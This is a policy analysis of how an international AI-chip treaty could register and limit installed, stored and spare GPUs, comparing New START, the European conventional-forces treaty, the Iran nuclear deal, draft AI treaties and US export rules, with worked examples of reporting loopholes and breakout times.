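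An owner could also exploit the gap by secretly removing trays from racks that the register still lists as full. A million GPUs fill about 13,900 racks, so taking one tray from each would give the owner more than 55,000 GPUs to use elsewhere, equivalent to about 139,000 H100s.

With a reporting threshold, owners could leave small changes for the six-monthly total. Under New START, a country had to report a bomber's visit to another location only if it lasted more than 24 hours. A chip treaty could similarly require no report for a tray returned to its slot within a day.

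A numerical threshold is easier to abuse. If a site had to send a prompt notice only when its number of installed chips changed by 100 or more in a day, ordinary repairs would rarely trigger one, because replacements cancel out removals. But an owner with 20 sites could add 99 chips a day at each and install about 360,000 in six months without sending a notice.

A cumulative threshold would keep an owner from avoiding notice by splitting a large change into small ones. The owner could be required to report once its unreported changes since the last update added up to 10,000 chips, or 1 per cent of its fleet. A state with 20 such owners could still add almost 200,000 chips before any of them had to report, so the state would need its own threshold too.

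The threshold should also count H100-equivalents. If an owner replaced 10,000 H100s with 10,000 GB300 GPUs, the chip count would stay the same, but the computing power would rise to about 25,000 H100-equivalents.

| Method | Repair reports a year | What it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Separate notice for each change | 120,000 | Changes still within the reporting deadline |
| Removal and replacement together | 60,000 | The same |
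| One file a day | 365, with 120,000 entries | The order of changes within a day |
| By rack only | None | Missing or exchanged trays |
| Only changes of 100 or more chips at a site in a day | Almost none | A large build-up in small steps |

The deadline matters as much as the method. If an owner has stored racks and empty slots, the number of chips it can install before the other side learns of it is:

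unreported chips = chips installed per day × days until the report

The table keeps the earlier assumption of 20 racks, or 1,440 GPUs, a day.

| Reporting rule | Longest delay | GPUs installed before the report |
|---|---|---|
| Daily file | 1 day | 1,440 |
| New START's rule for status changes | 5 days | 7,200 |
| Monthly total | 30 days | 43,200 |
| New START's six-monthly update | About 212 days | About 305,000 |

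The last row includes the 30 days that a country had to prepare its update.

A workable compromise would be to report deliveries, installations and moves of whole racks within five days, and tray replacements in daily files. Every six months the owner would also send a complete list. For large installations, negotiators might go beyond New START, which let a country load a missile first and report it afterwards. They could require 48 hours' notice before an owner moved more than, say, 50 stored racks into powered slots. (New START did expect a country to consider explaining in advance any action that it thought the other side might misread.)

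### One rack in the ledger

The sample ledger below follows one new GB300 rack under New START's deadlines. Its hypothetical owner starts with 7,200 GPUs installed in 100 racks and eight more in two spare trays, and takes ownership of the new rack when it leaves the factory. Each row gives the totals after the event.

| Date | Event | Stored | Installed | In repair | Spares | Total | Notice due |
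|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Opening position | 0 | 7,200 | 0 | 8 | 7,208 | Full update |
| 2 March | New rack leaves the factory | 72 | 7,200 | 0 | 8 | 7,280 | 28 February |
| 9 March | Rack reaches a warehouse | 72 | 7,200 | 0 | 8 | 7,280 | 14 March |
| 2 June | Workers install the rack in a powered slot | 0 | 7,272 | 0 | 8 | 7,280 | 7 June |
| 10 September | Technician removes a tray with a bad GPU | 0 | 7,268 | 4 | 8 | 7,280 | 15 September |
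| 10 September | Technician inserts a spare tray | 0 | 7,272 | 4 | 4 | 7,280 | 15 September |
| 16 September | Bad tray reaches the maker's repair depot | 0 | 7,272 | 4 | 4 | 7,280 | 21 September |
| 9 November | Repaired tray returns to the parts shelf | 0 | 7,272 | 0 | 8 | 7,280 | 14 November |

The owner's total stays at 7,280 through every event after the rack's delivery. A treaty with a single ceiling would need most of these notices only to check that no chips had gone missing.

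If the owner reported only on 1 March and 1 September, the other side would see the rack's 72 GPUs join the installed count but would not learn that they had spent three months in storage. The tray's 60 days in repair would not appear in any total either. An owner that knew the reporting dates could also time larger movements to fall between them.

The ledger also doesn't show a change of serial number. If the maker replaces the failed GPU with a new one, the owner still has 7,280 GPUs, but one is new to its list, and the failed GPU moves to the maker's list. Both companies have to report the exchange. Otherwise, the failed GPU will stay on the owner's list or disappear from both lists.

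The rack spent seven days in transit, within New START's limit of 30. That limit may be too generous for chips. Amazon's expected deliveries might amount to roughly 54,000 GPUs a month. If an owner bought that many and each took the full 30 days to arrive, it would always have 54,000 in transit, with no site where an inspector could count them. A ten-day limit would reduce that to 18,000, though racks travelling by sea might need an exception.

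## What do proposed AI agreements say about idle chips?

Proposals for AI agreements mostly regulate where chips are and what they are used for, so they contain little about idle chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes closest to a special rule for them, by requiring inspectors to confirm that certain chips stay switched off. But it does not limit how many chips a country may keep in storage, and no other prominent proposal appears to either.

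### Loose chips under the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues would give each country 120 days to find its covered chip clusters (those with more than 16 H100-equivalents) and gather them in declared facilities. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller groups of chips might have to move them into a larger site and use them remotely.

The draft's definition of a cluster seems to include a rack still in its crate. It covers loose GPUs less clearly, but a literal reading includes them too, because chips in the same place need no other connection to count. Under that reading, 17 H100s on a warehouse shelf would qualify, even if nobody had ever put them in a server.

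The commentary on the draft suggests a narrower reading. It describes clusters as "sets of interconnected chips above a small size", which would leave out loose chips. It also says that private citizens might collect "loose" chips to build an unmonitored cluster, and that governments would be expected only to make a reasonable effort to watch sales. Scher and colleagues decided against registering every chip because they expect few to be unaccounted for once countries have catalogued their clusters. That would be true only if the catalogue included warehouses, so the treaty text would need to specify whether it does.

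The draft would let groups of 16 or fewer H100-equivalents stay outside declared facilities, provided that their owner did not combine them, network them or rotate them among sites to avoid monitoring. It also forbids splitting a larger group to get under the threshold. A state that broke this rule would need 6,250 sites to hide 100,000 H100s in groups of 16, but an inspector who found one site would see only a lawful number of chips.

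### Storage, repair and scrap

On the broad reading, a warehouse full of AI chips would be a declared facility, open to inspection. Each country would send a register of its clusters every 90 days, twice as often as New START's full update. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity, connections and, where available, serial numbers. Countries would not have to report whether a chip is installed, although a lack of connections would suggest that it was not.

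Under the draft's rules for new chips, monitors would follow each chip from fabrication until its owner installed it in a declared cluster, but the draft does not define when a chip counts as installed. Chips in a rack bolted to the floor of a hall without electricity could count as either installed or uninstalled.

Any planned transfer of chips would need 14 days' notice and the approval of the coalition's technical body, and inspectors could watch the move. New START was looser, letting a country move a missile out of storage and report it within five days. Advance approval would make it hard to empty a warehouse quickly without breaking the rules. It would help less if the stored racks were in the same building as the empty slots, because moving them within the building might not count as a transfer.

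The notice period would also slow repairs. An owner can't know two weeks ahead which GPU will fail, so it might have to keep each broken one for 14 days before sending it to the maker. For a fleet of 100,000 chips with the 6 per cent annual removal rate assumed earlier, that would add about 230 chips to the 986 already in repair (100,000 × 0.06 × 14 ÷ 365). The technical body could avoid this by approving regular repair shipments in advance.

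Broken and surplus chips would still count as working until the technical body certified their destruction. Owners could not sell or reuse the parts without permission. This is the clearest case of the draft treating a chip outside a data centre the same as one inside.

The draft's only measure aimed directly at stockpiles is an optional limit on production. The United States and China, which would initially make up the coalition's Executive Council, could cap the number of AI chips made each year, leaving enough to replace ageing chips and allow modest growth. The cap would be meant to stop a country from building up a reserve and then leaving the agreement.

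A production limit restricts how fast a reserve can grow, but not how large it can become. Suppose a country may buy 250,000 chips a year and needs 200,000 of them as replacements. If it stores the other 50,000 each year, it will have 200,000 in reserve after four years without exceeding its allowance. The register would show these chips, but they would not violate the draft, which sets no ceiling on the total.

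### Chips that must stay off

If the technical body could not tell whether chips were being used for banned training, their owner would have to switch them off. Inspectors or approved devices would then continuously verify that the chips stayed off. Scher and colleagues think current remote monitoring is too insecure to rely on, so owners without inspectors on site might have to leave their chips off until the technology improves.

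These chips would sit in powered slots, like missiles in their silos, but would be required not to run. New START had no category for weapons in that state. If "installed" were defined by available power, these chips would be counted with the chips in use, even though they perform no operations.

The distinction matters most if a country abandons the agreement. A hypothetical country with 400,000 H100-equivalents switched off under inspection, all in installed GB300 racks, could probably restart them within hours of expelling the inspectors. If the racks were in a sealed warehouse instead, installing them at 20 a day would take about 111 days, even if every rack had an empty slot ready. The draft would require the chips to be off, but not removed from their racks. Moving them to storage would cost their owners more but would give other countries much longer to react.

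Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if governments dismantled all AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it would need for superintelligence. They prefer to keep the chips so that people can go on using existing AI models, and they rely on monitoring and the threat of enforcement to deter a breakout. The draft also allows for devices that could disable chips remotely. Citing earlier research, they estimate that hardware controls good enough to resist a capable state would take another two to five years to develop.

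### The Pause Button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments halt large training runs. It includes a global registry of the computing hardware supply, chain-of-custody records and checks on buyers' identities. Governments would trace chips from production to the organisations able to gather enough of them for frontier training. Stored chips would be traceable because the records begin at the factory.

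Most of these mechanisms come from Scher and Thiergart's 2024 work, so the two plans are not independent support for a registry.

Al Ramiah and colleagues mention a cluster capacity of 10^20 operations a second, which they say is typical of regulatory proposals. In theory, about 101,000 H100s could reach that speed, more than 6,000 times as many as the 16 in the draft treaty. Many warehouses of chips, as well as many data centres, would fall below a threshold that high.

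The technical controls that Al Ramiah and colleagues describe may matter more for idle chips. Under "offline licensing", a chip would work only while it held a valid licence, so plugging in a stored GPU would not be enough to start training. A "fixed set" would let a chip exchange data at high speed only with an agreed group of other chips, which would make it hard to combine small clusters from a warehouse into a large one. If such controls worked, the number of stored chips would be a weaker guide to how fast a country could break out. They concede that not all of these mechanisms are ready to use, particularly those that require hardware changes. The millions of chips already sold would lack these mechanisms unless they could be retrofitted.

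### A government's attempt to cap chips by country

The United States came close to imposing national limits on AI chips with its AI Diffusion rule of January 2025. The rule barred exports to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, capped exports to about 120 countries and exempted 18 allies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. Low-risk orders of up to 1,700 GPUs needed no licence. That limit is more than 100 times the number of H100s that Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep together without monitoring.

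The rule measured chips by "total processing performance", a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is 15,824 (989 × 16). Scher and colleagues use the same score to define an H100-equivalent. The score is a property of the chip, so it stays the same when the chip is in storage.

A cap on exports to a country applies to chips as they cross the border, so a chip that then spent a year in a warehouse would still have counted in full. It is less clear whether uninstalled chips counted toward the limits on companies, which Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes as relative shares and absolute caps on the chips a company could "deploy" in each country. "Deploy" could mean installing a chip or merely sending it there, and for a company with long construction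 delays the two counts could differ by many thousands of chips.

Stored chips can also distort a limit expressed as a share. Suppose a company may place 10 per cent of its chips in one foreign country. With a million chips installed worldwide, it could place 100,000 there. If stored chips counted in its worldwide total but not in its total for that country, buying 200,000 chips for a warehouse at home would raise the allowance to 120,000. A treaty that used shares would have to count stored chips in both totals or in neither.

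The caps were never tested. When BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, issued the rule, it said companies had 120 days before most of the requirements applied. Shortly before the 15 May 2025 deadline, the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The law firm also notes that the rule introduced security requirements for storing advanced AI chips. These were meant to protect the chips, not to limit how many an owner could store.

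By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A monitor who counted export licences would therefore have overstated China's stock by nearly 880,000 chips.

### Chip-location bills in Congress

The main American bill on tracking chips is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 to stop smuggling to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), but Congress had not enacted it by 3 December 2026. Supporters want to attach it, with other restrictions on chip sales, to the annual defence bill. Lau and colleagues report that the leaders of both parties in the House favour including chip restrictions. The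 chairman of the Senate Banking Committee also signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of one advocacy group gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65 per cent chance of passing. Lawmakers were still circulating revised wording in November, so a final law may differ from the committee's text.

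That text would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" within a year of enactment. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the Commerce Department could choose among several mechanisms, including a periodic audit or inventory where the buyer is permitted to keep the chips, or a signal from the chip that reveals its location.

The choice would decide whether the law did anything about stored chips, because a GPU in a crate cannot send a signal, though an auditor can count the crates. If the department relied on signals alone, it could not tell a warehouse of lawfully stored chips from a stolen shipment that smugglers had left switched off. Rehman, who describes the post as a quick reading by someone without legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an owner could move chips before the auditors arrived.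 That worry is greatest for warehouses, because stored chips are the easiest to move.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, though not in writing, that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has since said it will require some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

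Even if the bill passes, it would supply only half of what a treaty needs. It covers American chips abroad but not those in the United States, and it would give other governments no right to check anything. China has already condemned the wider package of bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### What the proposals borrow from arms control

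The AI proposals borrow heavily from nuclear treaties, but mainly their verification methods. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying rules on AI chips would be no worse than those nuclear arms control has already managed. It recommends that governments develop ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and set up an incomplete verification system early, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly. A register that first listed only large data centres and later added warehouses would fit that advice.

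Scher and colleagues cite a precedent for almost every article of their draft. They take the exchange of site locations from the 1991 START treaty and the monitoring of factory gates from a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles. They cite New START as an example of a treaty whose parties verify each other's compliance. They add that a precedent shows only that governments can carry out a measure, not that it will work for AI.

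Their model for chips in use is the inspection of civilian nuclear power, where a country may keep nuclear material as long as inspectors can confirm that its purpose is peaceful. Al Ramiah and colleagues also draw on the nuclear non-proliferation system, along with the ban on chemical weapons and an agreement on export controls. This helps explain why idle chips have no category of their own. Inspectors who want to know what a chip is used for have little to check while it is in storage, whereas New START's negotiators wanted to know how soon each side could add to its forces.

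### The parts of a two-category count

Negotiators who wanted to count installed and stored chips separately could borrow much from these texts. The table shows what each would count and how it would treat stored chips.

| Proposal or rule | What it counts | Stored chips |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Location, capacity and use | In declared facilities above 16 H100-equivalents; optional production limit to prevent stockpiling |
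| Scher and Thiergart | Ownership and location | Listed like any other chip |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Ownership, location and capacity | Traced from the factory |
| AI Diffusion rule | Exports to each country; each company's chips there | Count towards export caps; security requirements |
| Chip Security Act, committee text | Location of exported chips | Covered by audits, but not by signals |

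The draft by Scher and colleagues contains the common unit, the declared sites, most of the register, and the rule that a broken chip counts until it is destroyed. Adding a column for each chip's status would be a small change to the text, but it would require a test of whether a chip is installed, which the draft lacks. The draft also has no separate entry for working spares, so the register would not distinguish a chip kept for repairs from one that its owner had stockpiled.

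Empty powered slots are a larger omission. Scher and Thiergart's second register would list data centres that could take AI chips, to warn of where chips might turn up, but it wouldn't serve as a total that a treaty could limit. The draft by Scher and colleagues has rules for the chips in a building but doesn't count the empty slots where chips could be installed.

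## Could installed, stored and spare chips have separate limits?

Negotiators could set separate limits on installed, stored and spare chips in at least four ways, drawing on past agreements. The ceilings below are illustrative. If a state stores only 13 chips for every 100 it runs, separate limits would do little, because installing the whole reserve would add little to its running capacity. The limits would matter much more if an agreement required the state to take most of its chips out of service.

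### An invented state

Suppose a state has 1,000,000 installed chips, 130,000 stored chips and 20,000 that are spares or in repair, for a total of 1,150,000. Each chip has the computing power of one H100. The state also has 100,000 empty powered slots.

An honest owner that is still growing could have these holdings. If every new chip waits three months and no chips retire, a stock of 130,000 supports growth of about 63 per cent a year (1.13⁴ ≈ 1.63). Workers would install about 1,440 chips a day, or 20 racks of 72. At the failure and repair rates assumed earlier, about 10,000 of the 20,000 would be in repair, and the other 10,000 would be working spares.

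### Four ways to set the limits

Two ceilings modeled on New START's would allow the state 1,000,000 installed chips and 1,150,000 chips overall. If it installed the full 1,000,000, it could also hold 150,000 stored, spare or broken chips, in any mix. If it then moved 100,000 chips from racks into storage, it could hold a total of 250,000 uninstalled chips.

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe also set a total limit and a lower limit on active weapons, but its storage rules were much stricter. *Article IX*, part of a commentary on the treaty, explains that a tank counted as active unless it belonged to a designated storage site, even if it was in some other warehouse. Each site needed a continuous fence at least 1.5 metres high, with no more than three gates. Apart from small numbers removed for maintenance, a country had to give 42 days' notice before taking weapons out, and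 it normally had to return them within another 42 days. Each alliance could have at most 550 tanks out at a time, about 16 per cent of the 3,500 it would have to store if it held as many tanks as the treaty allowed.

A chip treaty on this model would count every chip as installed unless it was in a designated store or a declared repair area. The invented state could have about 20,000 stored chips (16 per cent of 130,000) outside its stores at once for testing or moving. Operators could tolerate giving six weeks' notice before installing a rack in a new hall, which takes months to plan, but repairs would need an exemption.

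Three separate allowances would be tighter. The state could have 1,000,000 chips installed, 130,000 stored, and spares and repairs equal to 2 per cent of the installed number, or 20,000. It could not fill unused room in one category with chips from another. A percentage suits owners of different sizes better than a fixed number, but the allowance shrinks with the fleet. If the state had filled its spares allowance and then retired 200,000 installed chips, the allowance would drop to 16,000, and 4,000 chips it had held legally would put it in violation. The treaty would have to give owners time to adjust.

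Iran's 2015 nuclear deal is a precedent for tying spares to the machines in use. Iran agreed to cut its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from nearly 20,000 to 6,100, with 5,060 of those remaining operational. According to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, the excess machines at Natanz went into storage under continuous monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Iran could take machines out of storage to replace failed or damaged ones, according to Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*. The deal also suspended production of new machines of this type unless the reserve fell below 500.

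The fourth design would cap powered slots at 1,100,000 and require the state to declare its stored chips without limiting them. The state could fill its 100,000 empty slots and buy another million chips for its warehouses. The European treaty similarly allowed each alliance 740 bridge-laying armoured vehicles in active units and any number in designated stores. This precedent for unlimited storage involves equipment that, according to the commentary, the negotiators considered less important than tanks or aircraft.

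| Design | Limits for the invented state | What it could lawfully do next | What a violation would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ceilings | 1,000,000 installed; 1,150,000 in total | Relabel stored chips as spares; move installed chips into storage | An extra chip in a powered slot, or a purchase without a matching disposal |
| Designated storage | The same | The same, with 42 days' notice before racks leave a store | A crated rack outside a designated store |
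| Three allowances | 1,000,000 installed; 130,000 stored; 20,000 spare or in repair | Install a spare when a chip fails | Stored chips relabelled as spares beyond 20,000 |
| Slot cap | 1,100,000 powered slots | Fill the empty slots; store any number of chips | A new powered hall, even with no chips in it |

Violations of the slot cap are the easiest to see from outside, and violations of the three allowances are the hardest, because a stored chip and a working spare may be identical and sit on the same shelf.

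### Breakout time for chips

In the nuclear case, a country's breakout time is how long it would need to produce the fuel for a small arsenal, as Iran Watch explains. It uses "sneakout" for producing the fuel at secret sites. Chips have no equivalent of the amount of uranium in a bomb, so negotiators would have to choose an excess that worried them and ask how long a state would need to reach it:

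breakout time = chips above the limit ÷ chips installed per day

This works only while the state has enough idle chips and empty powered slots. The invented state would need 69 days at its usual pace of 20 racks a day to exceed its installed limit by 100,000 chips, or 10 per cent. At 60 racks a day, it would need 23 days. The higher pace is a guess, because no owner appears to publish how fast it could install racks in an emergency.

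The next table shows how many chips the state could add. The yearly figures assume that the state finishes 300,000 more slots during the year, which would take about 600 megawatts, and that foreign suppliers stop selling it chips. A country with its own chip factories could also add their output.

| Starting position | Added in a month | Added in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today's holdings, 20 racks a day | 43,200 | About 140,000 |
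| Today's holdings, 60 racks a day | 100,000 | About 140,000 |
| Chips limited, but the state has built more empty slots beforehand, 60 racks a day | 129,600 | About 140,000 |
| Slots capped, but the state has stored a million chips beforehand, 60 racks a day | 100,000 | 400,000 |

The first three designs limit chips but not slots, so the state could lawfully prepare for a breakout by building empty halls. That would let it add 30 per cent more chips in the first month, but it would run out of chips soon afterwards. Under the slot cap, it could prepare by storing chips in warehouses. The first month would be no worse, and those 100,000 chips would not break the treaty, but over a year the state could add almost three times as many chips as under the other designs. To guard against both kinds of preparation, a treaty would need to cap slots as well as chips.

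These additions are modest for a state that already runs a million chips. With 140,000 more, a training run that would have taken 100 days would take about 88, if the work divided perfectly among the chips. The increase would not cross a threshold as clear as the one a country crosses in a nuclear breakout, when it gets its first bomb.

Time also matters because the rival has to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause AI development when one is six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would take 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. Catching up would take 8.6 months after a year of pause and 5.7 months after two years, because the model assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months while research stands still. In Gan's main example, the catch-up time falls below about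 6.9 months in month 19, and from then on deterring a secret advance requires more monitoring than the countries would be willing to accept. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of real countries.

A ceiling on installed chips, measured by their computing power, would remove the cause of the shrinking window in the model if it held. Limits on stored chips would also help, since a country could install its reserve while it was catching up. But equal ceilings, like New START's, might shorten the leader's warning time. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. A lower ceiling for the follower would preserve the leader's warning time, but the follower would have little reason to agree to it.

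Gan's breakout also begins with chips that are already installed. A limit on stored chips would not prevent that, so the parties would still have to check what the running chips were doing.

### New START's margin and a fleet that stops growing

New START's total limit of 800 was 14.3 per cent above its deployed limit of 700. With the same margin, a state allowed 1,000,000 installed chips could own 1,142,857 in total. The hypothetical state, with 1,150,000 chips, would exceed that total by 7,143, even though it holds only what it needs for its own growth.

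The margin would be enough for an owner growing by up to 71 per cent a year (1.143⁴ ≈ 1.71) if chips wait three months to be installed and the owner needs no spares. Setting aside 2 per cent of the installed number for spares and repairs reduces that to 59 per cent. An owner that doubled its fleet every year would have to install each new chip within about 70 days, even if it kept no spares. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 systems, reports that the performance of the leading ones doubled every nine months. An owner growing that fast would need a margin of 26 per cent of its installed computing power to cover a three-month wait.

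New START's margin allowed for missiles that were out of their launchers for maintenance. The negotiators did not need to leave room for a large stream of deliveries, because neither country was enlarging its force by half every year.

An installed ceiling would eventually put chip owners in the same position. Once its fleet stopped growing, the state would need only 50,000 stored chips for replacements, given the replacement rate and three-month wait assumed earlier. The other 80,000 would no longer be waiting for installation and would become a reserve created by the treaty.

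The stored allowance should therefore fall after the installed ceiling takes effect. It might drop from 130,000 to 50,000 over two years, giving owners time to cancel orders, sell chips or use them as replacements. Owners would probably argue that their contracts with chip makers run longer than two years. The simplest answer is to set the schedule before the treaty takes effect, since an owner that already had 80,000 surplus chips in a warehouse would have more to lose by agreeing to the schedule.

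Owners at their ceiling would also need to bring in new chips before they had destroyed the old ones. *Article IX* of the European treaty let a country take old weapons out of service and stop counting them while they awaited disposal, so that its units could stay at full strength as new weapons arrived. To prevent stockpiling, the country could have no more than 1 per cent of its holdings, or 250 items if that was greater, awaiting disposal at any time, at no more than eight sites.

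For the invented state, 1 per cent would be 11,500 chips. If the state replaced 200,000 chips a year, it would have to dispose of each old one within three weeks on average to stay within that allowance (11,500 ÷ 200,000 × 365 ≈ 21 days). A small allowance can therefore cover a large flow of replacements while leaving little room for a reserve.

### Spares that serve as a reserve

A spares allowance gives an owner a lawful reason to keep working chips outside its racks. With single-chip repairs, the invented state needs about 10,100 spares to cover chips away for repair, so an allowance of 20,000 gives it nearly 10,000 more than it needs. That is far more than the 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, but only 1 per cent of the chips the state already runs. Whether the excess matters depends on whether the treaty is meant to prevent small secret projects or to limit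 the size of the largest training runs.

Cutting the allowance to 1.1 per cent would remove most of the excess, but small owners and owners that send whole trays away for repair would need a higher one. Negotiators could set a higher percentage for small fleets and require large owners to repair trays on site.

The Iranian rule offers another protection. If owners may install a spare only when a failed chip comes out, even a large stock of spares can't increase the number of chips running. Inspectors would use serial numbers to match each installed spare to a removal. Owners could still break the rule, but they would have to leave a false entry in the register or fill a slot that was supposed to be empty.

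A harder problem is a reserve of parts that nobody counts as chips. Under the Iran deal, inspectors monitored only a few critical centrifuge components, chiefly rotor tubes and bellows. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Update on Iran’s Compliance with the JCPOA Nuclear Limits* warned that Iran might be making many of the other components unobserved, which would let it expand faster if it left the deal. According to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*, the Chinese company Huawei stockpiled AI chip parts, including dies (the bare processors) and high-bandwidth memory, before American export controls took effect.

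A factory still has to package dies and memory together before they can run. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC dominates the most advanced packaging and that no other company matches its scale and yield. That slows down anyone who holds only parts, but Huawei presumably expected to be able to package the dies it stockpiled. A treaty could require countries to declare finished dies and high-bandwidth memory as well as chips. Otherwise, tight limits on stored chips would give countries a reason to keep the parts unpackaged.

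### New chips in storage, old chips in racks

An owner's newest chips are often in its warehouse because they have just arrived, so a count of chips tends to understate the reserve's computing power. Suppose the invented state runs H100s but its 130,000 stored chips are GB300 GPUs, each equal to about 2.5 H100s. The reserve would then equal 325,000 H100s, almost a third of what the state has running.

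The state would not need empty slots to use them. At full load, a GB300 rack delivers roughly 60 per cent more computing power than H100 servers drawing the same electricity. The state could replace old servers with new racks on the same power supply, though it would probably have to fit the hall with liquid cooling first. It would then report fewer installed chips than before, so it would not breach a ceiling on the number of chips.

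Counting in H100-equivalents would prevent most of this. The stored chips would exceed an allowance of 130,000 as soon as they were delivered, and each swap would raise the installed total. The owner could still store its best chips and run its worst, but this would no longer gain it any extra allowance.

The slot cap is more vulnerable. If negotiators measured it in kilowatts, a state could refit every hall with GB300s and run about 1.74 million H100-equivalents on the power needed for 1.1 million H100s. Negotiators would have to lower the cap with each generation of chips or add a limit on installed computing power.

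### Counting errors under a tight limit

Suppose a state hides 50,000 chips and also keeps as many declared chips as a treaty allows. Under a high ceiling the hidden chips make little difference, but they become more important as the ceiling falls:

| Ceiling on all chips | What the state really has | Excess over the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,050,000 | 5% |
| 500,000 | 550,000 | 10% |
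| 100,000 | 150,000 | 50% |
| 50,000 | 100,000 | 100% |

This matters even for the simplest kind of deal, in which each country destroys an agreed share of its chips. Inspectors can confirm that a chip has been destroyed much more easily than they can confirm what a working chip is computing. But if one country overlooks 5 per cent of its rival's chips, a deal meant to leave the rival with 10 per cent could leave it with 15.

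Separate limits make the same counting error larger in proportion to the limit. A hidden stock of 50,000 chips is 5 per cent of the invented state's installed ceiling, but 38 per cent of its stored allowance and two and a half times its allowance for spares. The hidden chips are no more dangerous under separate limits, but a rival might know the total well enough to trust a single ceiling and still be unable to tell whether the state was complying with a small sub-limit.

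Current estimates suggest that errors of this size are likely. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from its figure for other owners, which inflated its world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent. A treaty register would have the same problem if a seller and a buyer both listed a chip. Smuggled chips could instead make the count too low. *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. The top of its range is 1.6 million. The difference of 940,000 is almost half of China's total computing power, which the median implies is roughly two million H100-equivalents.

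An error that large would defeat a tight ceiling whether or not the treaty divided the chips into categories. Governments could reduce it by collecting sales and shipping records now, before a treaty gives anyone a reason to falsify them. They could also start with a high ceiling and lower it only as the count improved. That would leave more chips running in the early years, which supporters of an urgent halt would find hard to accept.

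### The case for a single total

A single ceiling on all chips would remove the need to decide whether a rack without a pump is installed or whether a test bench is doing real work. Repairs and installations wouldn't change the count, so owners would need to report only purchases, sales and disposals, plus enough about each chip's location for inspectors to find it. The European treaty used single totals for combat aircraft and attack helicopters. New START's long dispute over converted launchers and training silos suggests how much trouble a definition can cause, although that dispute was about whether items counted at all, a question that could also arise under a single total.

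A single total also counts every chip as if it were running. If the parties set it at a level they could tolerate with every chip running, no party could gain a military or commercial surprise by installing its stored chips. The invented state could run about 1,140,000 chips under a ceiling of 1,150,000, and its rival would have accepted that possibility when it agreed to the ceiling.

A single ceiling disadvantages owners with long delivery times. Under a ceiling of 1,000,000, the state could install only about 870,000 chips if it kept its present ratio of stored and spare chips. Once its fleet stopped growing, it would need about 5 per cent of its installed number in storage and 1 per cent in repair, so it could run about 943,000. Separate limits would then let it run only 57,000 more chips, or 6 per cent of its fleet, and its rival could allow the same increase more simply by raising the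 single ceiling. For two states with stable fleets and small reserves, a single ceiling is the better choice.

A single total would still require warehouse inspections, because stored chips count towards it. If the parties refused to open their warehouses, they could not verify that total, but they could still check a limit on powered slots at data centres. A slot cap would then be the most useful of the four designs.

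Separate limits have a clear advantage when an agreement requires states to stop using chips they are unwilling to destroy. Suppose the invented state agrees to cut its installed chips from 1,000,000 to 200,000. A single limit of 200,000 on all its chips would force it to sell or destroy 950,000, which would have cost about $32 billion at the H100's original price. A limit of 200,000 on installed chips, with a limit of 1,150,000 on the total, would let it keep those 950,000 in sealed storage instead. Unlike surplus warheads, the stored chips could do useful civilian work if the agreement ended or governments later decided it was safe to run them.

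The state would then have a reserve almost five times as large as its running fleet, and the treaty would protect rivals mainly through the time needed to reinstall the chips. The state would have 900,000 empty powered slots, including those it had just emptied. At 60 racks a day, it could add 129,600 chips in the first month, raising its running capacity by 65 per cent, and fill every slot in about seven months. At 20 racks a day, filling them all would take 20 months. If the state instead left the chips switched off in their racks, rivals would not get this delay.

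A slot cap would lengthen the delay further. If the state also had to dismantle the power supply and cooling for all but 250,000 slots, it could add only 50,000 chips before it had to rebuild. Its rivals could watch the rebuilding by satellite. But dismantling cooling plants is expensive, and a state that hoped to get its chips back one day would also want its data centres back.
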